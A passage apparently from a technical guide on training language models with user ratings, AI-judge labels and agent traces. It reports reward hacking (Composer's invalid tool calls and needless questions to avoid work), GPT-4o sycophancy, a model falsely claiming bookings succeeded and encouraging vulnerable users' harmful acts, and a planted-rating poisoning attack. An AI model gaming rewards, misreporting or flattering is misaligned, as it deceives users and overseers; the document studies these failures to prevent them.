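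Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on difficult tasks because of how Cursor filtered its training data. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, ordinary attempts brought negative rewards, but attempts with an invalid call brought none. Training made the ordinary attempts less likely, so Composer increasingly made invalid calls on those tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

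A second problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making difficult edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so asking a question avoided the risk of a penalty for a bad one. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Tab's reward for showing nothing is 0 by design, because an unwanted suggestion is a distraction, but a similar zero in Composer let the model avoid work that users had asked for.

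A support team could make the same mistake by dropping every conversation that timed out or went to a human agent. If the remaining conversations about difficult refunds have mostly bad ratings, training will favour responses that lead to timeouts or handoffs. The team should decide how to score each of these outcomes before filtering the log.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to catch, because real users complain when a model stops doing useful work. This only works if users notice the problem and dislike it. Composer's users could see that their code hadn't changed, but Meta's users gave more heart reactions to the version that kept saying goodbye.

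### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It considers the ratings a likely contributor because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but it doesn't estimate how much of the increase in sycophancy they caused.

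OpenAI's usual pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results.

An A/B test can miss this problem, as the blunt-and-flattering example shows. If the shop trains on thumbs and then compares the old and new assistants by their share of thumbs-up, the same selection bias affects both steps. Switching from blunt to flattering replies would raise that share from 29% to 71% while satisfaction fell from 80% to 60%. The test needs a measure that doesn't depend on who chooses to rate, such as grades on a random sample of replies or the number of customers who have to contact the shop again.

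After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more serious harms in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talk to simulated users, trained it with KTO on the users' feedback, and repeated the process with the updated model.

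In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. A support assistant could learn something similar if customers give a thumbs-up to "I've issued your store credit" before checking whether the credit has arrived.

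In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of the users gave positive feedback when it encouraged them, and these users' background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. Someone who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

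The researchers tried to prevent these behaviours in two ways. Adding safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training.

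The researchers designed some simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), uses thumbs ratings from real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It looks for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Those with a moderate or severe risk of doing so had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

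When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings varied with the type of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average, possibly because they hadn't noticed. Ratings were well below average when the conversation seemed to have distorted the user's value judgements or actions. Thumbs may therefore reveal harms that users come to recognise, but they are a poor way to detect false beliefs.

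### Deliberately misleading ratings

Some users may also rate answers dishonestly to change the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a person with no access to the training system could do this using only prompts and votes. They mixed planted ratings with ordinary preference data and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO. When the planted ratings made up a tenth of 2,000 examples, the model's rate of choosing a false statement about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the problem.

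The effect of planted ratings depended more on their number than on their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, 100 planted ratings still had a strong effect when mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. A large volume of honest feedback therefore protects less than it might seem to.

The attack was weaker when the model wrote its own answers. The model rarely repeated the false facts unless the researchers used far more planted ratings, but it often produced insecure code. The effects also appeared with DPO, though at much lower reported rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers didn't test commercial systems, which may have additional safeguards.

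A team can reduce the risk by limiting how many ratings each account contributes and checking for bursts of similar prompts. It should also exclude conversations where the user dictated the answer and then praised it. A thumbs-down can trigger a review of a reply about a fact, such as the refund period, but ratings shouldn't decide which answer is right.

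## Labels from AI judges

The shop already has a judge that checks replies against the policy. To turn it into an RLAIF labeller, the team asks it to compare two replies and stores the winner as the chosen response. The prompt barely changes, but each mistake matters more because a training file uses every verdict as a label instead of averaging thousands of them, as a quality report does.

### From scoring replies to comparing them

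A judge that scores responses one at a time may be poor at choosing between two responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of comparisons within a prompt. Picking its top-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved over a random pick.

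On 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Accuracy still ranged from 66% for pairs with the smallest quality gaps to 94% for those with the largest. It will often be near the low end of that range for two replies from the same support assistant, because they tend to be similar in quality.

### Why a good ranking can hide bad labels

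In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. Each comparison had one visitor's vote. The table shows how well each judge matched the votes on single pairs (Cohen's kappa) and on the ranking of the systems (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The last column shows how much more the judge favoured its own provider's systems over others than the voters did, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

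| Judge | Single pairs, kappa | Ranking, tau | Favour for own provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | +0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.04 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku ranked the systems in almost the same order as the voters, but often disagreed with them on individual pairs of answers. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the votes. Also, a vote records which answer one visitor liked, and that may not be the more accurate one. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results.

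A judge can rank model versions correctly and still mislabel many individual pairs. Suppose version 8 of the support assistant gives a better reply than version 7 on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the better reply 65% of the time, with random errors. Version 8 then wins $0.6 \times 0.65 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 53\%$ of the verdicts. Over 4,000 prompts the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the judge will almost certainly rank version 8 first, even though about 1,400 of its 4,000 labels will be wrong.

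Random errors like these weaken the training signal without pushing the model in any particular direction, but a constant bias does push it in one direction. Suppose the shop has many pairs of equally good replies, each with one reply in plain prose and one with bullet points. A judge with only random errors picks the bulleted reply about 50% of the time, and a biased judge picks it 60% of the time. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 shrinks the margin of error from 10 points to 1, but the biased judge still picks the bulleted reply 60% of the time. DPO then magnifies the bias, as it does when a reply's source predicts its label. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the bulleted reply over the plain one by $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$, though real training stops short of this optimum.

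### Order of presentation

AI judges can favour a reply because of its position in the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges pairs of similar-length summaries of science articles, with each pair shown in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders, and so contradicted themselves, for 24% to 53% of pairs. Which position they favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, it was the one next to the article.

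The size of the bias also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when a judge clearly followed position, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later response 99.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 64% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five other models, but the test used two identical responses, which a judge can easily call a tie. Responses that are close but different are a harder test and more like the pairs in a training file.

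The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders and keep only the pairs where the same reply wins both times. Suppose a judge picks the better reply 80% of the time when that reply is in the favoured position and 60% of the time otherwise. With one randomly chosen order, 70% of its labels are right. If its errors in the two runs are independent, it picks the better reply both times in 48% of pairs and the worse reply both times in 8%. The team keeps 56% of the pairs, and 86% of those labels are right. Real errors are partly shared between the runs, so the gain is usually smaller. Swapping the order does not correct a preference for bullet points, because the bullets move with the reply.

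Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "equal" and had them analyse each criterion before deciding, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But with both changes, the judges named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. That may be the correct result for near-identical summaries, but it leaves a team with few training pairs. The researchers had no human labels, so they couldn't test whether the consistent winners were better.

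Scoring responses separately doesn't fully avoid order effects, because the order of items in a rubric can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares rankings made with a fixed item order and a balanced one. Even for the least biased judge, the top-ranked response changed in 21% to 38% of cases.

### Length and style

When Zarei and colleagues let summaries vary in length, the longer one won 74% of the decided comparisons. After they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more facts.

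Soumik tested AI judges for length and formatting bias on pairs that a fair judge should call a tie. The longer responses contained padding, and the formatted ones had the same content in Markdown. Each figure is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted response minus the share for the other response.

| Judge | Longer | Formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
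| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

People may find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The AI judges are older models. The length column shows that a correction that suits one judge could make another worse.

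The best general remedy in the study combined judging each pair in both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. To reduce formatting bias, a team can also strip the Markdown from both replies before judging. To measure length bias, it can have people label some of the same pairs. If they choose the longer reply 55% of the time and the judge chooses it 70%, the judge has a 15-point bias toward longer replies to correct.

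### Preference for its own or related models' text

An LLM judge may pick its own wrong answer because it is biased toward its own output or because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Whenever a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and asked the judge again. The judge's preference for its own answer counts as bias only to the extent that it exceeds its preference for the replacement.

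On average, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. On one set of everyday requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 38% chance of winning, but only 5 percentage points of that were specific to its own text. For a Gemma model, it was 23 points out of 44%, so the bias is sometimes real. A judge's weakness on a topic is often the bigger problem, and switching to a different judge of similar ability may not fix it.

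Hiding the models' names isn't enough to remove a judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests judges on medical questions, it removed only about 8%. A judge from a different company from the model it scores can still be biased. In Han and Kim's data, Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but scored Anthropic's well above the voters' ratings.

A less obvious form of the problem is **preference leakage**, where a judge favours a model because that model learned from data written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small model, one on answers from GPT-4o and one on answers from Gemini 1.5, and had both teachers judge the copies against each other. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50%, and the win rate under its own teacher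 is 20% higher than that. The leakage score averages this excess over the two copies.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In one variant, the two teachers only labelled pairs for DPO, as a judge does in RLAIF, and wrote no training answers. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. Training on a judge's labels therefore seems to pass on fewer of its preferences than training on its answers, though this result covers one small model and one pair of judges. Leakage also varied a lot between pairs of judges, and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

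Style seems to be part of the cause. The judges couldn't reliably recognise text from the models they had taught, but a small trained classifier told three such models apart 82% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. On a separate set with human labels, a debiasing prompt didn't help, but adjusting the judge's output with held-out examples reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

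The shop should therefore avoid having one model family both write the chosen replies and label the pairs. Using the same judge to label the pairs and test the trained assistant creates a similar conflict.

### Missing context

A judge without access to the refund policy can't check whether the window is 30 or 60 days, so it may choose the friendlier or more detailed reply. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that judge answers about images. These judges favour the more informative answer over the one the image supports. When the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, they were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

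The judge therefore needs the same context as the assistant. A team can test whether the judge uses it by changing "30 days" to "60 days" in the policy and repeating the comparison. If the judge still prefers the 30-day reply, it isn't relying on the policy.

### Corrections that the judge misses

A customer's follow-up can also contain evidence the judge lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether judges recognise improvements that come from such feedback. They used two kinds of data:

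- **Synthetic errors.** A model damaged 500 good answers in four ways each: swapping cause and effect, omitting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing the logic. It also wrote a short user complaint explaining the fix.
- **Real conversations.** The researchers took 1,000 answers that drew negative feedback from users. A model had first removed feedback that was only a matter of taste or specific to one user.

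Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the feedback and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, the same model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, as a labelling judge might. The lower half of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other one didn't.

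| | Synthetic, Gemini | Synthetic, Qwen | Real, Gemini | Real, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 80.8% | 89% | 53% |
| Cases fixed only with feedback | 205 | 574 | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the fixed revision | 54.6% | 80.8% | 34.0% | 54.0% |
| Judge preferred the unfixed revision | 39.0% | 17.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |
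| Tie | 6.3% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 5.5% |

Feedback clearly helped both models fix problems, but in real conversations, when only one revision fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% to 54% of the time. When the synthetic errors were the only difference between two texts, the judge chose the original answer over the damaged copy at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when the texts also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone and formatting, and the researchers think the judge favored them for that reason.

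Judges were also less accurate on problems they couldn't solve on their own. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on problems it could solve without feedback and 72.2% of the time on those it could solve only with feedback.

The results for real conversations are less certain than the percentages suggest. Human annotators and the model largely agreed about which revisions had fixed the problem in synthetic data (kappa 0.81), but kappa was only 0.24 on 63 real examples. Some revisions may therefore have been wrongly counted as the only successful ones, and the judge may have been right to reject them. A revision that follows the user's feedback can also be incorrect, since users can be wrong. The researchers had no human verdicts on the pairwise comparisons because annotators found the long, specialised answers too hard to compare.

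The synthetic results are firmer but vary by model. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the successful revision 95.2% of the time. The study involved no training, so it doesn't measure how much such labels would harm a model.

Even so, it is a serious warning against relabelling user feedback with a general-purpose judge. If the 215 real cases in the Gemini column became training pairs, the judge would label 73 correctly, reverse 135 and call 7 ties. Hiding the follow-up from the judge keeps one user's later wishes out of the data but also hides the evidence for a valid correction.

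A team can first decide whether the follow-up makes a factual claim or expresses a personal wish, then handle the two cases separately. For a claim, it asks the judge a narrow question, such as "Which refund period does the policy give, and which reply states it correctly?" If nothing in the context confirms or refutes the claim, a person should decide.

### Checking the judge against people

Before using a judge's labels, a team needs to know how often people agree with them, and on which kinds of pair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a set of expert-labelled cases that nobody uses while developing the judge, with enough examples of each important task and outcome. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts or which model wrote each reply.

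Suppose the shop's judge has labelled 10,000 pairs, and staff check 100 from each of three groups, or slices. Precision here is the share of the checked labels that staff confirm. The numbers are invented.

| Slice | Pairs in the file | Precision in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | 6,000 | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| Tone | 3,000 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Handover to a colleague | 1,000 | 61% | 51% to 70% |

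The judge's precision is about 85% when weighted by the size of each slice, but it is barely better than chance on handovers. Training on those labels could teach the assistant to avoid or overuse handovers. The shop should have people label all 1,000 handover pairs, or leave them out. It could keep the tone pairs with a graded loss, using 0.80 as the probability that a label is right.

People should also review pairs where the verdict changes with the order of the responses, where judges disagree, or where a customer's correction contradicts the judge. They should check a random sample of the confident verdicts too, because a judge can be consistently wrong. The calibration needs repeating whenever the rubric, the judge model or the type of question changes.

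A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two groups' ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The shop should calibrate its judge against staff who know the policy when checking the refund rule, though customers may be the better reference for tone.

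Human labels can improve a judge as well as test it. *JudgeProfile* (2026) keeps a judge's verdicts on individual attributes and learns from reference labels how much weight to give each. Across 21 judges, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

### Cohen's kappa and vote shares

Two labellers can agree often just because both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

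$p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each labeller chose at random but kept the same overall proportions. In this example, the shop's judge and a staff member compare replies from versions 7 and 8 on 100 prompts.

| | Staff prefer version 8 | Staff prefer version 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers version 8 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge prefers version 7 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
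| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge and the staff member agree on 85 of the 100 pairs, so $p_o = 0.85$. Expected agreement is $0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.78$, which gives $\kappa = 0.07/0.22 = 0.32$. The judge would also have agreed with the staff member on 85 pairs if it had always chosen version 8.

Kappa also depends on how the team records the verdicts. If the team had shown the replies in random order and recorded the chosen side ("left" or "right") instead of the chosen version, both labellers would pick each side about half the time. Expected agreement would then be 0.50, and the same verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. A kappa therefore means little without the categories and their frequencies. Agreement between people on the same task is a useful benchmark. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), agreement between people averaged 0.80, and 27 of 54 AI judges reached the top tier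 when compared with that benchmark.

Kappa can only be calculated for a set of labels, because the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, depends on the label proportions across the set. A rule such as "discard pairs with a kappa below 0.6" therefore makes no sense. A low kappa can show that a slice or a rubric needs work, but it can't identify which pairs are bad.

Vote shares can help with that. Suppose five people compare each pair of replies, either reply is equally likely to be the better one before they vote, and each person independently picks the better one 75% of the time.

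| Vote | Share of pairs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 24% | 99.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 96% |
| 3 to 2 | 35% | 75% |

The team could keep the pairs with at least four matching votes and review or down-weight the rest. Five AI judges would give weaker evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Han and Kim's study, three judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs where all three named a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Unusual human votes explain some of this difference, so it isn't all due to shared bias. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which the voter disagreed about 40% of the time even when twelve judges all agreed.

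*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a risk score for each item, based partly on how easily small changes to the input alter the judges' verdicts. The score needs no human labels and can flag some items on which the judges agree but are wrong.

### Recalibration during training at Reflection AI

A judge calibrated on responses from an earlier version of a model can become unreliable as the model changes. To address this while training Beam, a large open-weight model, Reflection AI collected new human labels every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, using responses from the latest versions of Beam and from comparable outside models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Five annotators compared each pair of responses and rated nine qualities, such as correctness, coverage and focus.

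People's priorities changed as the model improved. Coverage had the most influence on which response they preferred from early versions, but later it mattered less and focus mattered more, perhaps because the stronger versions already covered the question. A judge still using the early priorities would have kept rewarding extra material. Reflection AI periodically recalibrated its judge by testing different prompts against the human labels, until the judge matched the labels better than the annotators matched one another. This was somewhat easier than it sounds, because the company averaged only the three closest of the five labels, which removed some of the disagreement.

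After training on customer-service tasks that sometimes required asking for missing details, Beam began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI used two additional graders. One flagged unneeded content, including these questions, and the other flagged withheld content, such as a clarifying question in place of an answer. The company weighted each flag according to its precision, meaning how often human labels confirmed it, then multiplied the main reward by the results. A flag that is right 90% of the time can therefore cut the reward more than one that is right 60% of the time, which limits the damage from false alarms. Beam asked fewer unnecessary questions afterward.

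Reflection AI's main reward came from a judge that compared each new response with a fixed response to the same prompt. The judge saw the new and fixed responses in the same order for every comparison on that prompt. The training algorithm rewards a response only for doing better than the others to that prompt, so an advantage from position cancels out when they all share it. Keeping the order the same wouldn't remove position bias from DPO pairs, where the chosen and rejected responses occupy different positions. Reflection AI also subtracted a length penalty because the judge favoured longer answers.

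These measures took several attempts. In the first version of the training recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as Beam learned to exploit the judge, and in the second it levelled off early. With the final recipe, the company predicted from automated comparisons that Beam would beat another open model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. This close match is strong evidence that the judge was accurate on average, but it doesn't show how many individual labels were right, because errors in both directions could cancel out.

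## Multi-step agent traces

A judge can often point to the sentence in a reply that breaks the refund policy, but finding the fault is harder when the assistant also takes actions. Suppose the shop's assistant can process returns. To settle the kettle case, it looks up the order, checks the delivery date against the policy, opens a return, picks a resolution, adds a note and submits the form. The log may hold only one verdict for all six steps, such as whether the customer received the right store credit.

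Most actions in a failed attempt can be sound. If an attempt takes 20 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and any wrong action spoils the result, then 64% of attempts fail. The average failed attempt contains 1.6 wrong actions and 18.4 right ones. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the blame or the praise.

Copying the final verdict onto every action also produces contradictions. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to web agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks and found conflicting labels in 39% of one dataset and 27% of another. For example, clicking the "sort" button is labeled right in an attempt that succeeds and wrong in one that fails later, even though the page and the click are the same.

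### Whole attempts, continuations and single steps

The simplest pair uses the task as the prompt, a successful attempt as the chosen response and a failed one as the rejected response. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) uses such pairs to train a research agent with DPO. It first removes truncated, repetitive and malformed attempts, and it adds a fine-tuning loss on the chosen attempts.

For a whole attempt, the log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over its actions:

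$$\Delta(\text{attempt}) = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $s_t$ is everything the model had seen by then. The loss pushes down the probability of every action in the rejected attempt, including the sound ones. If both attempts begin with the same text, the terms for that text cancel, and the loss compares only what follows the first difference. But separate attempts usually differ in wording from the first action, so the terms rarely cancel unless a team generates both attempts from one shared beginning.

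| Type of pair | Prompt | Each response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts | The task | Every action | Sound actions in the failed attempt count as bad |
| From the first divergence | The task and the shared steps | Every action after the split | Later actions still share the blame for one mistake |
| Single steps | The task and the shared steps | One action | The pair may target a step that didn't matter |

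Chen and colleagues got higher success rates with step labels than with attempt labels. They merged matching page states from several attempts into a tree, used it to label individual actions, and trained with KTO, which doesn't require paired examples. On 300 tasks across real websites, the success rate was 27.1% with attempt labels and 34.4% with step labels. On 50 Chinese shopping tasks, the rates were 72.9% and 77.6% respectively, a difference of only two or three tasks.

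### Pairing logged steps by page state

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) builds single-step pairs from a web agent's logs. A checking program, which Verma calls a guardrail, marks each action PASS or FAIL and gives a reason. The log also records the page's address, the agent's goal and a hash of the page's content. Verma groups steps that share all three, then pairs each passing action in a group with each failing one. In the book's example, the goal is to set high priority, and the failing action sets the field to "Low".

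Compared traces must have the same goal, so the log needs several attempts at the same task. In this invented example, the shop processes one return three times in a test copy of its system, with the goal "Resolve return 5512 under the refund policy".

| Attempt | Page | Hash | Action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | /returns/5512 | 9f2c | Set resolution to "Full refund" | FAIL: delivery was 40 days ago |
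| 2 | /returns/5512 | 9f2c | Set resolution to "Store credit" | PASS |
| 3 | /returns/5512 | 41ab | Set resolution to "Store credit" | PASS |

Attempt 3 had already filled in the note, so its page has a different hash and falls into another group. The first two attempts give one training tuple:

- **Prompt:** the goal, the screenshot and the content of page 9f2c
- **Chosen:** set resolution to "Store credit"
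- **Rejected:** set resolution to "Full refund"

The number of pairs grows quickly on busy pages. Ten passing and six failing actions in one state produce 60 pairs, so a team should cap the number of pairs per state. Actions that crash the page should stay in the log as failures, since Cursor's experience with invalid tool calls showed that discarding such failures is risky. Verma's logs come from Claude, but the model being trained is a Qwen model, so both actions in each pair are off-policy.

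In *TGPO*, the gap in success rate between TGPO and ordinary DPO on the shopping tasks is about 6.5%. Verma cites this figure as the loss from pairing whole attempts, but both methods already used step labels. The KTO comparison above is better evidence for Verma's choice, and its gains of 7.3 and 4.7 points are similar in size.

### Same page, different history

Two attempts can reach the same page with different information. If one assistant has checked the delivery date and another has skipped that step, both see the same form, but only the first is ready to submit it. Verma's grouping would put them together. Verma's code also takes the prompt from the passing step, so the finished pair would not show the difference and would violate the same-context condition.

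Matching the history as well as the page removes this error but leaves far fewer comparisons. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often steps matched within groups of eight attempts at the same task in WebShop, a simulated online shop. About 90% of steps shared their current state with another step, but only 59% also shared the previous state, and 9% shared the previous four.

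In their reinforcement-learning experiments, training only on steps with fully matching histories failed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that remembered four earlier steps, comparing steps by current state alone gave a 74.7% success rate on WebShop. Giving more weight to comparisons with longer shared histories gave 78.1%. When the model remembered only two steps, comparing by current state alone was slightly better.

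Chen and colleagues use a compromise that would also work for a pair file. They merge two states if the addresses match after removing inessential parameters, and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since reaching that address. This rule also helps when a changing advert or clock gives two equivalent pages different hashes.

In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026), 34% of steps in WebShop and 45% in ALFWorld, a simulated household, had no usable comparison, because either no other attempt reached a matching state or every attempt that did ended the same way. These figures come from eight attempts per task, but a production log often has only one.

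Fan and Liu fill the gap by estimating how promising each state is from the results of attempts that passed through it or through similar states. If 30% of attempts succeed from the state before an action and 60% from the state after it, the action gets a credit of 0.3. Adding this credit raised success on WebShop from 67.6% to 71.5%. But the credit only scores an action and doesn't supply an alternative, so DPO would still lack a second response.

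### Actions that pass but don't help

Opening the order page for the third time breaks no rule, so a guardrail may pass it, and the action can then become a chosen response. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measure whether an action helps. A judge compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a short run of actions that may have made the difference. The researchers then restore the states before and after those actions and let the current model continue several times from each:

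$$\hat\Delta = \text{success rate from the state after} - \text{success rate from the state before}$$

The judge selects the actions, but they earn extra credit only if the difference in outcomes is positive. Adding this credit to the reinforcement-learning method improved average results across three environments by a relative 9.9% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

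A support team can apply the same test to a pair by continuing the trace many times after each of the two actions. With eight continuations per action and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 25 percentage points, so five successes against three is weak evidence that one action is better. Fifty continuations per action reduce the standard error to 10 points.

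### Mistakes that surface later

A checker can also mark the wrong step as the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a team of agents asked how many films appear in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieves the table at step 12. At step 16 another misreads it and leaves out *Demon Slayer*, so step 19 reports five films instead of six. The wrong answer is visible at step 19, but that step correctly reports the result of a faulty comparison. A preference pair built at step 19 would mark "six" as the preferred answer even though the earlier steps lead to five.

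DeFA traces how later steps used earlier information, then looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. With the best of three models, it identified the exact step in 52.7% of 184 failures, compared with 43.5% for the strongest earlier method. The same model identified the step 17.9% of the time when simply asked to read the whole log and name it. On 300 failures from a newer benchmark with deliberately injected errors, DeFA's best result was 80.3%. Even good diagnoses therefore need testing, because on the first set DeFA would place almost half the preference pairs at the wrong step.

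### Restarting from a saved state

A team can test a suspected mistake by restarting from the step just before it, trying another action and letting the model finish. This also provides a second attempt from the same state when the logs contain only one. *HPFA* (2026) uses this idea to define a root cause as the earliest step whose replacement can turn failure into success when all later steps are regenerated.

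The restart has to restore the environment as well as the conversation. Otherwise, the conversation may show that the assistant opened a return that doesn't exist in the returns system. In coding, the restart has to restore more than the project folder, because an agent may have installed software elsewhere on the machine. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), the full state consists of the filesystem and the memory of running processes.

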